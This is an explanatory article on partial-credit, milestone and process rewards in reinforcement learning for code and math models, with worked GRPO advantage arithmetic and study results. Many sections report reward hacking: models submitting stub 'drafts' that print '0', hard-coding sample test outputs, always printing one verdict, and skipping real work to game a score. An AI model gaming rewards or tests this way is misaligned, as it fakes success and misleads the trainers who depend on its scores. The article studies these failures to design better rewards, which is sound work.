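# Partial-credit and process rewards in reinforcement learning for code and math: what they gain and how they are gamed

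## How models are trained on code and math, and why partial credit is added

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a check gives the attempt a numerical score called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers apply this method to large language models after those models have learned to predict text. It suits code and mathematics because a computer can check whether a program passes its tests or a final answer matches the known one.

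When only fully correct results earn reward, a model that almost never solves a hard problem gets zero on nearly every attempt, and the algorithm has no better attempt to learn from. Developers therefore add partial credit, which rewards a result that is incomplete or wrong but meets some lesser condition. They also use process rewards, which go to the individual steps of a solution. These additions can speed up learning, but a model may learn to collect the extra reward without solving anything, and a worse attempt may score higher than a better one.

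### The training loop

Each round of training starts with problems from a large pool. The model being trained (the policy) writes several complete attempts (rollouts) at each problem. The rollouts differ because the model picks its words partly by chance.

A program called the verifier then scores them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the usual checks. For mathematics, the model must put its final answer in a fixed format, such as a box, so that a simple rule can compare it with the known answer. For competition programming, the verifier runs the code on prepared test cases. The simplest score is the binary outcome reward, which is 1 if the result passes completely and 0 otherwise. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports code experiments that used 64 problems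 with 16 rollouts each, so the verifier scored 1,024 programs for every update to the model.

The update needs a baseline, some idea of what reward to expect on this problem, because a success means more on a hard problem than on an easy one. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict that expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on an earlier DeepSeek model, introduced a cheaper method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each rollout with the others for the same problem. The result of the comparison is the rollout's advantage:

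advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely after the update, and rollouts with a negative advantage become less likely.

Suppose the policy writes eight programs for one problem and only one passes all the tests. The rewards are one 1 and seven 0s, with a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of about 0.33. The successful program gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.33, or about +2.65, and each failure gets (0 − 0.125) / 0.33, or about −0.38. (Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which gives +2.47 and −0.35.) The update pushes the policy strongly towards the successful program and slightly away from each failure.

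If all eight programs fail, every reward is 0, so the mean and standard deviation are also 0. The formula becomes zero divided by zero, and *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that standard implementations set the advantage to zero in that case. As a result, the verifier's scores do not change the model. The same thing happens when all eight programs pass.

### How often a group gives no signal

How often such groups occur depends on how hard the problems are for the policy. If the policy solves a problem with probability *p* and writes *G* rollouts, the chance that they all succeed or all fail is *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*. With eight rollouts, that chance is under 1% for a problem the policy solves half the time, 43% for one it solves one time in ten, and 92% for one it solves one time in a hundred.

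Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, ran a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, eight times on each of 37,970 math problems before any reinforcement learning. The model was right every time or wrong every time on 51.4% of them, so a trainer who drew problems at random would waste about half the computation.

*Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports more waste in code training. It used a larger model, Qwen3-8B, with ten rollouts per problem and up to four tries in each. Under a binary reward, typically 60 to 70% of groups gave no signal. Under the paper's denser reward, VeRPO, which credits individual tests, the share stayed below 25% for most of training. Both figures include groups in which every rollout passed, so they overstate how often the problems were too hard.

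*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) looks only at all-wrong groups. It found that across training checkpoints of two GRPO variants, performance tended to be lower when a larger share of problems had no correct rollout. This correlation is weak evidence that all-wrong groups harm training, because a weaker model will have more of them whatever the reason it is weak.

Some remedies keep the reward the same but change which problems the model trains on. DAPO generates rollouts for more problems than it needs, drops the groups whose rewards are all the same, and refills the batch. Koyluoglu predicts which problems will give mixed results before generating any rollouts. In tests, DAPO needed about twice as many rollouts as prediction to reach the same accuracy. Prediction raised the best accuracy on held-out math problems from 41.6% to 42.9%, compared with 37.5% for the untrained model. But Koyluoglu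 points out that no way of choosing problems can produce a signal from a problem that the policy never solves.

Partial credit can give the update a direction even when every program fails. Suppose eight programs all fail a problem with ten unit tests, which are small checks that each run the program on one input. Five of the programs pass two tests, two pass five, and one passes eight. A binary reward gives all eight programs zero. If the reward is instead the share of tests passed, the mean is 0.35 and the standard deviation is about 0.21. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −0.71 for the five weakest programs, +0.71 for the middle two and +2.12 for the best.

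The push is also strong. The best of these failed programs gets an advantage of 2.12, not far below the 2.65 for a fully correct program in the earlier group, because dividing by the standard deviation stretches whatever differences the group contains. Li and colleagues suggest that this scaling can amplify the effect of partly correct programs when fully correct ones are scarce. So it matters a great deal whether the partial scores rank the failed attempts correctly.

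### Kinds of intermediate reward

A milestone reward gives credit for reaching a stage. *SecureCodeRL* (2026), a project on training models to write secure code, uses a typical scale to score how well a program works. A program with a syntax error gets 0, one that parses as valid Python gets 0.2, one that runs without an error gets 0.4, and one that also prints some output gets 0.6. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests passed. The scale is a response to the fact that many of the model's programs crashed or printed nothing, but it also lets a program get more than half of the full reward when every answer it prints is wrong.

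For longer programs, the stages can be more specific. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) describes training on programs that load data, fit a model and save predictions. A second language model inserts print statements into the code to mark these stages, and each marker printed when the program runs adds 0.1 to a starting score of −10. A program that runs to the end instead receives its performance on the task as its reward, generally between −1 and 1, so an unfinished program can't score higher than a finished one.

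A pass-rate reward is the share of unit tests that a program passes, as in the worked example. It needs no extra equipment, because the verifier already runs the tests for a binary reward, which discards the detail of how many passed. The scale is finer when a problem has more tests, and that number varies between problem sets. Wang and colleagues count an average of 96 tests per problem in CodeContests, a collection of programming-contest tasks, and 53 in TACO, another collection, where the median is only 10.

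Milestone and pass-rate rewards both score the finished program, so under GRPO every word of the rollout still receives the same advantage. A process reward model (PRM) is trained to score each step of a solution, and its scores can show where the solution went wrong. *DeepSeekMath* describes a step-level version of GRPO in which the advantage at each word is the sum of the normalised scores for the current step and all later ones. If a rollout starts well and then goes wrong, its early steps can therefore receive a different advantage from its later ones.

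A prompted grader does a similar job without special training. It is a general language model instructed to score steps, whole proofs, or the items of a rubric, which is a list of explicit criteria. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) favours rubrics because a process reward model gives a number without a reason. It also criticises earlier rubric methods for adding the items into a single score for the whole rollout, which made correct steps in a failed attempt less likely along with the mistakes. Its own method ties each rubric item to the relevant step.

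Trainers can also mix these rewards with the outcome. In a comparison on a very small model, *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) defines the process reward as the proportion of correct steps and combines it with a binary reward for the answer:

reward = λ × process reward + (1 − λ) × outcome reward

The experiments set λ to 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The choice affects how much reward a solution with a wrong answer can earn. At λ = 0.9, a solution with perfect marks for its steps but a wrong answer earns 0.9, while one with a right answer and no credited steps earns 0.1.

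### How developers train a process reward model

A PRM is trained on solutions with a label on each step, and the labels are the expensive part. Early researchers paid people to write them. For *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They showed annotators a model's solution beside a reference solution and asked for the first step with a major mistake, meaning a step that was false or that made the right answer unreachable unless the solver undid it. They labeled all earlier steps correct, and that step and all later ones incorrect. After cleaning, they had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

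For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI collected far more labels, about 800,000 on 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a harder collection. They had annotators mark each step positive, negative or neutral. To make labelling more efficient, they selected solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, since the PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each. *DeepSeekMath* reports that about 20% of the labels in this dataset are wrong, despite careful annotation.

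In *Math-Shepherd*, Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues (2023) labeled solution steps without human annotators. They cut a solution off after a given step, had a language model complete it eight times from there, and checked each final answer against the known one. The step's "soft" label is the fraction of completions that are right, so three out of eight gives 3/8. Its "hard" label is 1 if any completion is right and 0 if none is. They trained their process reward model (PRM) on the hard labels.

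The human labels measure whether a step is correct, while these labels measure its value, meaning its expected contribution to reaching the right answer. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), draws this distinction. A false step gets a hard label of 1 if one of eight completions still reaches the right answer, and a correct step gets 0 if the model writing the completions cannot solve the rest of the problem.

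### Choosing among answers and training on scores

Developers can use a finished PRM for selection or for training, and success in one is weak evidence of success in the other. In selection, the unchanged policy writes many solutions to a problem, the PRM scores them, and the user keeps the one with the highest score. In training, the PRM's scores become the reward, and the training algorithm changes the policy in whatever way raises them.

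In the best-known early result, Lightman and colleagues used a process reward model (PRM) only to select among solutions. The solutions it picked were correct on 78.2% of a sample of MATH test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained only on whether final answers were right. They deliberately did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions, so these figures are not evidence that a PRM makes a good training reward.

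Uesato and colleagues trained a policy using scores from a process reward model (PRM), which had learned from human labels for each solution step. The policy proposed 96 candidates for every step, the PRM selected one, and the policy then learned to imitate the finished solutions. This model got 12.9% of final answers wrong. A model trained similarly, but using a reward model that learned only from final answers, got 12.7% wrong, so the human step labels did not improve final-answer accuracy.

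The reasoning, however, was worse without some form of step-level judgement. Uesato and colleagues counted how often a solution with a correct answer contained at least one bad step. The best model trained directly on final-answer correctness, without human-written solutions to imitate, had such errors in 12.4% of cases, against 3.8% for the PRM-trained model. The human raters often disagreed, and the 12.4% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2.1% to 22.8%.

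*Math-Shepherd* gives results for both uses on the same model. Training Mistral-7B with step rewards raised its accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, and then using the PRM to select among its answers raised accuracy to 43.5%. When Peiyi Wang and colleagues trained the model with a learned outcome reward instead, accuracy rose to 31.3%. This comparison favours step scores, but both rewards came from trained models, so it does not show that step scores beat a direct check of the answer.

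The survey by Liu and colleagues finds the same division in later work, where PRMs are often better for selection but their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear. A likely reason is that selection can only pick from solutions an unchanged policy wrote, while training keeps making high-scoring text more common, including text that scores well because the PRM is wrong about it. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek left trained reward models out of the reasoning stage of R1-Zero, an early version of its model, because it had seen them exploited in large-scale training.

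### Reward hacking and miscalibrated rewards

Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the measured reward without achieving the task the reward stands for. A simple example comes from *Agnostics* (2025), a project on teaching models less common programming languages. The trainers gave a reward of 1 for passing all tests and 0.2 for code that ran without an error but printed a wrong answer. The partial reward then rose faster than the full one. In the outputs the trainers inspected, the model often labelled its answer a "draft" and wrote a program that did not address the problem, such as one that printed only "0".

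The GRPO formula shows how a bonus of only 0.2 could do this. Suppose seven of eight programs crash and one prints "0". The rewards are 0.2 and seven 0s, so the mean is 0.025 and the standard deviation is about 0.066. The program that prints "0" gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a full solution would get in its place. The size of the bonus cancels out whenever no rollout in the group earns more. If one of the crashing programs had been a full solution instead, the program that prints "0" would have got only about +0.15.

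A miscalibrated reward ranks attempts in the wrong order, so training favours the worse one even when every attempt is genuine. In an example from Li and colleagues, a program must compute, for every cell in a grid of numbers, the product of all the other cells modulo 12345. One of the model's programs multiplied the entire grid into a single enormous integer and divided by each cell in turn. It passed 84% of the tests before the numbers grew so large that it timed out. Another program, closer to the reference solution but with a logical error, scored lower. Training on the pass rate therefore makes the brute-force approach more likely and the more promising one less likely. Which program was nearer to success is debatable, since the slow one computes correct products, but small repairs won't make its method fast enough.

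The two faults need different fixes. A rule that denies credit to any program that ignores its input would stop the program that prints "0" from earning credit, but it would change nothing in the grid problem, where both programs read the input and try to compute the answer.

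## Credit for milestones such as running without an error

The bonus that led the model in *Agnostics* to submit "drafts" printing a fixed string also measurably hurt performance. *Agnostics* trained Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, to solve programming-contest problems in Lua, a scripting language that is scarce in the text models learn from. One copy earned only the standard binary reward, while two others also earned the 0.2 bonus for wrong programs that ran without errors. The tests of all three counted only full solutions.

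| Training | Benchmark problems solved | Held-out contest problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Binary reward | 23.00% | 24.76% |
| With 0.2 credit, first run | 18.57% | 13.33% |
| With 0.2 credit, second run | 20.16% | 15.62% |

(The appendix text calls the binary model the Fortran model, but the scores are those of the Lua model. The Fortran model reached only 15% on its own version of the benchmark.)

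The benchmark column is weaker evidence than it looks, because two other binary runs, on an earlier version of the training problems, scored 19.87% and 21.58%, which puts the second partial-credit run within the usual spread. The gap on the held-out problems is much larger, at about 26 of 105 problems for the binary run against 14 and 16 for the partial-credit runs, though there is only one binary run. Both partial-credit models also scored well above Qwen 3 4B's 11% on the benchmark before training, so they learned some real Lua as well as the trick.

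The trainers also tried giving credit to programs that passed only the public tests, which are the examples in the problem statement. Models tended to hard-code the answers to those examples, and the trainers settled on the binary reward.

### When a stub beats an honest attempt

Simple arithmetic explains the drafts. Call a program that ignores the problem and prints a fixed string a stub. It never crashes, so it earns 0.2 every time. Suppose an honest attempt solves the problem with probability *p*, crashes or times out with probability *c*, and otherwise prints a wrong answer. Its average reward is:

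1 × *p* + 0.2 × (1 − *p* − *c*) + 0 × *c* = 0.2 + 0.8*p* − 0.2*c*

The stub earns more whenever *c* is greater than 4*p*. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time earns more by trying, unless its programs crash or time out more than 40% of the time. If it solves the problem only 1% of the time, the stub earns more once its programs crash or time out more than 4% of the time.

A model's success rate can easily be this low in a language it barely knows. Before training, Qwen 3 4B solved about 1% of the benchmark problems in OCaml. The trainers had Claude Sonnet 4 label the faults in a sample of its OCaml programs, and 55% had syntax errors. With a 0.2 bonus, a stub would have earned at least twice as much on average as an honest attempt.

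The advantage of a stub that prints "0" shrinks as the model learns to write code that runs. If real attempts never crash, they always earn at least as much as the stub. But printing "0" is much easier to learn than a programming language, so the model is likely to find the stub first, and training then does little to change this behavior. If all eight samples in a group are stubs, they all earn 0.2 and provide no signal. A full solution in the group would be strongly reinforced, but a model that has mostly stopped attempting the problems rarely writes one.

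### Why a smaller bonus may not help

The obvious fix is to make the bonus smaller. With a bonus of size *b*, the stub has the higher average reward when *c* exceeds *p*(1 − *b*)/*b*, so cutting the bonus from 0.2 to 0.02 raises the threshold from 4*p* to 49*p*. The smaller bonus is much safer, except on problems the model almost never solves.

GRPO weakens this protection, because the size of the bonus cancels out when no rollout in the group earns more. If *k* of *G* rollouts earn the bonus and the rest earn nothing, each of the *k* gets:

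advantage = √((*G* − *k*) / *k*)

For one stub among eight rollouts, this is √7, or 2.65. In groups of 32, the size that *Agnostics* used, it is √31, or 5.57.

A full solution in the group changes the stub's advantage, because it sets the scale against which GRPO measures the bonus. Some variants of GRPO skip dividing by the group's standard deviation, which also changes the advantage. The table gives the stub's advantage in a group of eight.

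| Group | Bonus 0.2, GRPO | Bonus 0.02, GRPO | Bonus 0.2, no division | Bonus 0.02, no division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stub, seven crashes | +2.65 | +2.65 | +0.18 | +0.02 |
| One full solution, one stub, six crashes | +0.15 | −0.33 | +0.05 | −0.11 |

When a group contains one full solution, any bonus below one seventh of the full reward gives the stub a negative advantage, so reducing the bonus helps on problems the model sometimes solves. But if the model solves a problem only one time in a hundred, 92% of groups of eight contain no full solution, as do 73% of groups of 32.

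Without the division, the size of the bonus matters in every group. But common optimizers such as Adam rescale the whole update, so a small bonus has a small effect only if other groups in the batch contain larger rewards.

### Graded scales in earlier code training

Milestone scales are older than GRPO. *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gave a program −1.0 if it did not compile, −0.6 if it crashed, −0.3 if it ran but failed any test, and +1.0 if it passed them all. It then subtracted the score of a baseline program that the model wrote by always picking its most likely next token.

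If the baseline program crashes, a program that runs but fails a test gets +0.3, and a full solution gets +1.6. If the baseline program runs but fails a test, another program that does the same gets zero. The credit for merely running therefore fades once the model's usual attempt runs. Because the rewards are not divided by a standard deviation, this credit also stays small compared with the credit for a full solution.

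The scale still gives the model an incentive to write stubs. A stub beats honest attempts on average when crashes are more than 4.3 times as common as full solutions, close to the ratio in *Agnostics*. For compile errors, the ratio is only 1.9. Le and colleagues do not report stubs. One likely reason is that they also trained the model, with equal weight, to imitate correct human-written programs. This training steers the model away from stubs however much reward they earn.

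*CodeRL* (2022) reports that performance fell most when training used the raw scores, which punish every incorrect program, without a baseline. This supports giving relative credit to imperfect programs. The ablations vary the baseline and the method for crediting individual words, so they do not show that four grades work better than two. The paper's supplement reports that training made compile errors, crashes and failed tests less common and passes more common, so the reward was at least compatible with real progress.

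*Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reused the four grades but added a riskier rule for problems without unit tests. On those problems, a program earned +1 for compiling and −1 otherwise, so any stub that compiled got the top score. The method, PPOCoder, also used rewards based on the program's syntax tree and data flow, according to *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of reward design. These rewards can lower an empty program's score when the trainer compares its syntax tree and data flow with those of a reference solution.

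*SecureCodeRL* bases its case for milestone rewards on how programs failed. About 60% of failed programs printed a wrong answer, 25% printed nothing, 8% timed out, 5% crashed and 2% ran out of memory. Some of the programs that printed nothing had computed a value and lacked only a print statement. A binary reward scores that mistake the same as a syntax error, so the project's scale gives 0.6 to a program that prints anything.

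That generous step makes a stub attractive. If we ignore credit for partly passed tests, an honest attempt scores 0.4 more than the stub when it solves the problem, 0.4 less when it crashes, and 0.6 less when it has a syntax error. The stub therefore earns more on average once crashes are more common than full solutions.

The project tested each model on 20 problems, too few to show whether the graded reward helped. The best reinforcement-learning version wrote valid Python for 12, against 9 for the model before reinforcement learning. Its 5% test success rate came from one program that passed at least one test. Two other versions did worse than the starting model, with 3 and 5 valid programs. The project also had no run with a binary reward for comparison.

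The reported rewards also do not match the scale. The total reward is 0.6 times the functional score plus 0.4 times a security score, and every program got full marks for security. With nine of the 20 programs valid, the average should be at least 0.45. The paper reports 0.40, which is the security part alone, so the evaluation seems to have given no credit for milestones.

### Progress markers in machine-learning programs

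*Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* uses a frozen copy of the agent's own small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to insert progress markers. It marks seven events: importing packages, loading data, defining a model, reporting a training loss, finishing training, reporting a test loss and predicting the test labels. The agent doesn't insert the markers itself because it could then print them without doing the work.

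The separation removes the most direct incentive to fake progress, but credit can still be assigned wrongly. The scorer searches the program's terminal output for the marker text, and the paper describes no check that would stop the agent from printing the same text. The agent could learn the wording from its prompts, about half of which ask it to improve an earlier program and include that program's output. It could also earn genuine markers for steps that achieve little, such as fitting a trivial model. A small model that inserts the markers may also make mistakes, for instance by judging a function by its name instead of by what it does.

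The wide gap between the scores of failed and finished programs gives stronger protection. If each marker counts once, matching all seven raises a failed program's score only from −10 to −9.3. But the paper describes the credit as 0.1 per match, and if repeated matches count, a program that printed its training loss on every pass through the data could collect far more than 0.7.

The large penalty for failure also favours caution. Suppose a simple program reliably scores 0.6, and a more ambitious one scores 0.7 when it works and about −9.5 when it fails. The ambitious program has the higher average only if it fails less than about 1% of the time. Agents did drift towards quick, simple programs, although the trainers attribute this to a training system that collects more samples from programs that finish early.

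In tests on three example tasks, average scores rose and levelled off sooner with the markers. Without them, training runs more often failed to produce any valid submission. The study used only tasks on which the untrained model could write a valid program at least once in 128 tries, so it does not show that markers can get learning started on a task the model never completes.

Rewarding only the final score did not prevent shortcuts. In one task, the agent had to train a model and use it to pick out the phrase that carried a tweet's sentiment. An agent rewarded only for its final score skipped the training, coded the scoring formula directly, and searched the test text for the best phrase.

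### Milestones for agents that repair software

An agent that fixes a bug in a large codebase may spend a hundred turns searching files, editing code and running tests. If the only reward is a pass or fail at the end, the trainer cannot tell which turns helped. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* recommends rewarding individual steps when a program can reliably verify the intermediate state. It also advises trainers to check that any stand-in for success tracks actual success.

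Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MILE*, built a reward of this kind from two measures of progress:

- **Files found.** Each file relevant to the fix counts 0.2 once its path appears in the agent's search results and 1 once the agent has seen its contents. The measure is the average over all relevant files.
- **Tests fixed.** This is the share of the target tests that the agent's edits have fixed, minus a penalty for breaking tests that used to pass. A second copy of the environment replays each edit and runs the tests in the background.

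The measures have weights of 0.05 and 0.2. On each turn, the agent receives the change in the weighted total as reward. Cui and colleagues adapted this approach from a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell.

Because the reward depends only on changes in the agent's progress, reading the same file again earns nothing. If the agent breaks a working test and then repairs it, the loss and the gain cancel. The method also passes a discounted fifth of later gains back to earlier turns, but the turn that broke the test keeps 82% of its penalty even if the repair comes on the next turn. A fixed bonus every time the agent ran tests would be much easier to exploit, because the agent could keep running them and put off submitting.

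They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,952 tasks and tested it on two sets of real software problems, SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro.

| Reward | Solved, Verified | Solved, Pro | Average turns, Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.6% | 30.8% | 79.6 |
| Final result only | 59.4% | 34.7% | 115.5 |
| Final result and files found | 60.7% | 35.8% | 96.4 |
| Final result and tests fixed | 62.0% | 38.0% | 87.3 |
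| All three | 63.8% | 39.3% | 81.8 |

Credit for fixing tests added more than credit for finding files, and the two together also kept the runs short. Rewards for well-formed tool calls and for using preferred tools did much less. Cui and colleagues reimplemented G-RA, an earlier method that gives these rewards once the final reward passes a threshold. With G-RA, the model solved 57.9% of the Verified problems and 34.1% of the Pro problems, compared with 58.2% and 33.9% with ordinary GRPO.

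In the bug-fixing experiments, the milestones helped by separating useful turns from useless ones in groups that had both passing and failing rollouts. The usual argument for partial credit, that it gives a signal when every attempt fails, cannot explain these gains because the trainers discarded any group in which all rollouts passed or all failed. Discarding those groups also removed the cases in which GRPO would have inflated a small bonus. The trainers did not divide by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, but switching to GRPO's formula lowered the Verified score only to 62.7%.

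This is the best evidence here for milestone rewards, but it has limits. The scores come from the best of the checkpoints tested every five steps, which inflates the results for every method. The reward needs a list of relevant files and a set of target tests, so it suits tasks with a known fix. Raising the weight on either measure too far lowered performance.

A second version of the reward, for writing a whole codebase from scratch, counts tests passed and caps each turn's change at a gain of three tests or a loss of six. An agent might exploit the caps by breaking 30 tests in one edit, which would lose credit for only six, and then repairing three per turn to regain credit for all 30. Training would not directly favour the edit that broke the tests, because it would still score below zero. The trainers report no such behaviour, and their agents took fewer turns after training than before.

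### Format rewards

Trainers can reward mathematical solutions for their format, though these have no equivalent of code running without an error. The DeepSeek-R1 report describes rewarding R1-Zero for placing its reasoning between set markers, in addition to rewarding it for a correct answer.

If a reward gives one point for correct format and one for a correct answer, the format point teaches the model early in training to write solutions that the verifier can parse. Once every rollout follows the format, the point raises all rewards equally. GRPO then removes it by subtracting the group mean, which leaves only the difference between right and wrong answers.

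The bonus for running code would fade in the same way if every program ran. But the easiest way to avoid a crash is to write a trivial program, whereas putting an answer in a box hardly interferes with working it out. The format reward can still conflict with solving the problem when long solutions hit a length limit before the model finishes the required format. An honest attempt then risks the format point, while a quick guess secures it. If we ignore lucky guesses, guessing earns more on average whenever the limit cuts off honest attempts more often than they succeed.

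A format reward can also make training look more successful than it is, because the total reward rises when the model merely learns the layout. *Agnostics* avoided this by asking for code in the layout the models used by default, so it needed no format reward.

Cui and colleagues instead used a penalty, which subtracted 0.25 from the reward for each invalid tool call and added nothing for a valid one. For a fixed number of calls, this gives the same incentive as a bonus of 0.25 for each valid call. But an agent can choose how many calls to make, and forty valid but useless calls would add 10 points under the bonus and none under the penalty.

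## Credit for the share of unit tests passed

A program can run without an error and still compute nothing useful, so many trainers instead use a pass-rate reward, the share of unit tests the program passes.

*Klear-Reasoner* (2025), a report on an 8-billion-parameter model for mathematics and code, defends this reward by arguing that a program may be mostly correct and fail on only a few unusual inputs.

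Under this reward, a stub that always returns the same output earns credit only for the tests where that output is correct, but on some problems that is most of the tests.

### Earning credit without solving the problem

If a problem has only two possible answers, one of them is correct on at least half of the tests. Suppose 70 of 100 tests expect "NO". A program that always prints "NO" earns 0.7, while a real attempt that crashes half the time and otherwise passes 90% of the tests averages 0.45. A binary reward would give both zero.

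*Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning from collective rewards, describes a task to write a graphics driver. Some tests checked how the driver compiled shaders, small programs for a graphics chip. In 93% of the visible compile tests, the expected outcome was a failure, so a driver that rejects every shader passes nearly all of them. The top three scores were between 0.71 and 0.76, and rejecting every shader accounted for about 80% of each, or almost 0.6. The best legitimate driver scored 0.37.

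One fix is to multiply the pass rates for the two kinds of test, as a cryptography task in *Avalon-M1* did for valid and invalid inputs. A program that always returns the same verdict then gets 1 × 0 = 0, but one that guesses at random still gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on average. A simulated guesser would have scored about 12,200 points, eight times as many as a partial but genuine implementation. Adding the two pass rates and subtracting 1 would have given both programs zero on average.

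*Avalon-M1* suggests setting zero reward at the score of a trivial solution and giving credit for trivially answerable tests only in proportion to the pass rate on the other tests. It also suggests checking automatically that stubs which always pass, always fail or print nothing score about zero.

Models can also earn partial credit by printing stored answers. Contest problems usually include a few sample inputs with their outputs. If two of ten tests are those samples, a program that recognises the two inputs and prints their outputs earns 0.2 under a pass-rate reward and nothing under a binary one. The models in *Agnostics* did much the same when they got credit for the public tests.

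*X-Coder* (2026) examines 700 attempts by a model trained on a pass-rate reward at LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems. In 56 attempts the model hard-coded sample inputs and outputs, and in four it printed a constant or a similar guess. Of these 60 programs, 59 failed all the hidden tests, and the other one also contained a correct general algorithm.

Since 566 of the 700 attempts passed, the hacks make up 59 of the 134 failures, or 44%. The model seems to hard-code answers mainly when it cannot solve the problem, which is when partial credit can raise its reward the most. But the count covers only one model, so it does not show that the pass-rate reward caused the hard-coding. The benchmark counts only full solutions, so its score does not reveal the hard-coding.

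Luo, Tan and colleagues (2025) rejected partial credit in *DeepCoder* because of this kind of hacking. They wrote that rewarding a model for passing *K* of *N* tests may lead it to print the answers to public tests or settle for passing simple edge cases. They instead gave their 14-billion-parameter model a reward of 1 for passing every test they ran and 0 otherwise, and it reached 60.6% on LiveCodeBench. Their reasons are a judgement, since they report no run with partial credit for comparison.

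Luo and colleagues did observe a related trick, in which models learned to recognise common test inputs and print memorised answers on problems with few tests. They therefore removed every problem with fewer than five tests. A binary reward would not have prevented the trick, because a program that prints the memorised answer for every test passes them all.

### Brute force and faulty tests

A brute-force program tries every possibility, so it gives correct answers on small inputs but runs out of time on large ones. It is an honest attempt, so if the reward ranks it above a more promising program, the reward is at fault.

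In the grid problem from Li and colleagues, the brute-force program passed 84% of the tests. Such a program's reward depends on how many small inputs the test-writer happened to include. If only 20 of 100 tests had been small enough for it, the same program would have earned about 0.2.

Luo and colleagues reduced this problem by running only the 15 tests with the longest inputs. But if the whole suite lacks large inputs, a brute-force solution can earn the full binary reward too. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) gives this as a possible reason why training on weak tests hurt its model.

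Pass rates have an advantage when some tests are wrong. *X-Coder* puts the error rate of its test labels at 5.27%. If the errors were independent, a correct program would pass all of 20 tests only 34% of the time, so a binary reward would reject most correct programs. A pass-rate reward would still give correct programs about 0.95 on average. Real errors probably cluster in certain problems, so a binary reward would reject fewer correct programs than this. Errors that favour one kind of solution over another distort both rewards.

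### A controlled comparison with the binary reward

Li and colleagues tested whether pass-rate rewards lead to better models. They trained three open models on 3,521 problems from LiveCodeBench and LeetCode and evaluated them on 403 others. Each run had 768 updates, with 16 rollouts per problem. Within each comparison, only the reward changed.

They used GRPO for all three models and, for one of them, also REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts in the group and does not divide by the standard deviation. In the table, pass@1 is the chance that a single program solves a problem, and pass@16 is the chance that at least one of 16 does.

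| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

A two-point difference on 403 problems is about eight problems, so no single row is strong evidence. But the pass-rate reward gave a lower pass@16 in all four comparisons and never raised pass@1 by more than 0.3 points.

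With the DeepSeek model under GRPO, the pass-rate reward sped up early learning, but the benefit faded as training went on. The early benefit was smaller under RLOO, perhaps because RLOO, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

Partial credit does not seem to have helped the DeepSeek model learn problems it could not otherwise solve. Under GRPO, the pass-rate and binary runs solved the same 2,650 training problems and failed the same 774. They differed on only 97, and each run solved about half of those.

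Two shorter comparisons gave opposite results. In *Klear-Reasoner*, the model scored 61.0 on LiveCodeBench after 100 updates with the pass-rate reward and 59.2 with a reward based on passing every test. In *Magistral*, a report on reasoning models from the French company Mistral, Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a 24-billion-parameter model for 250 updates. With the pass-rate reward, they discarded a third as much data because of rewards that didn't differ, but the model scored 2% lower on LiveCodeBench.

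A gain after 100 updates and a loss after 250 are consistent with an early lead that fades, though the two projects used different models and data. The higher average reward in *Klear-Reasoner*'s pass-rate run, which the paper also cites as an advantage, is not evidence of better programs, because a program's pass rate is never lower than its binary score.

### Which way partial scores push the model

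The pass-rate reward failed even though it provided a varied signal. Li and colleagues found at least three different pass rates in 77.5% of the groups whose rewards differed at all. They then asked whether the resulting updates made correct programs more likely.

To find out, they took a model from early in pass-rate training and selected problems on which all 16 of its programs had failed. A stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, supplied a correct program for 392 of these problems. For each problem, they made one small GRPO update from the 16 failed programs and measured:

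change = log-probability of the correct program after the update − log-probability before it

A positive change means the update made the correct program more likely. Most changes were close to zero. For comparison, Li and colleagues added a rewritten version of the correct program to each group and gave it a reward of 1. The changes then became clearly more positive under both the pass-rate and the binary reward.

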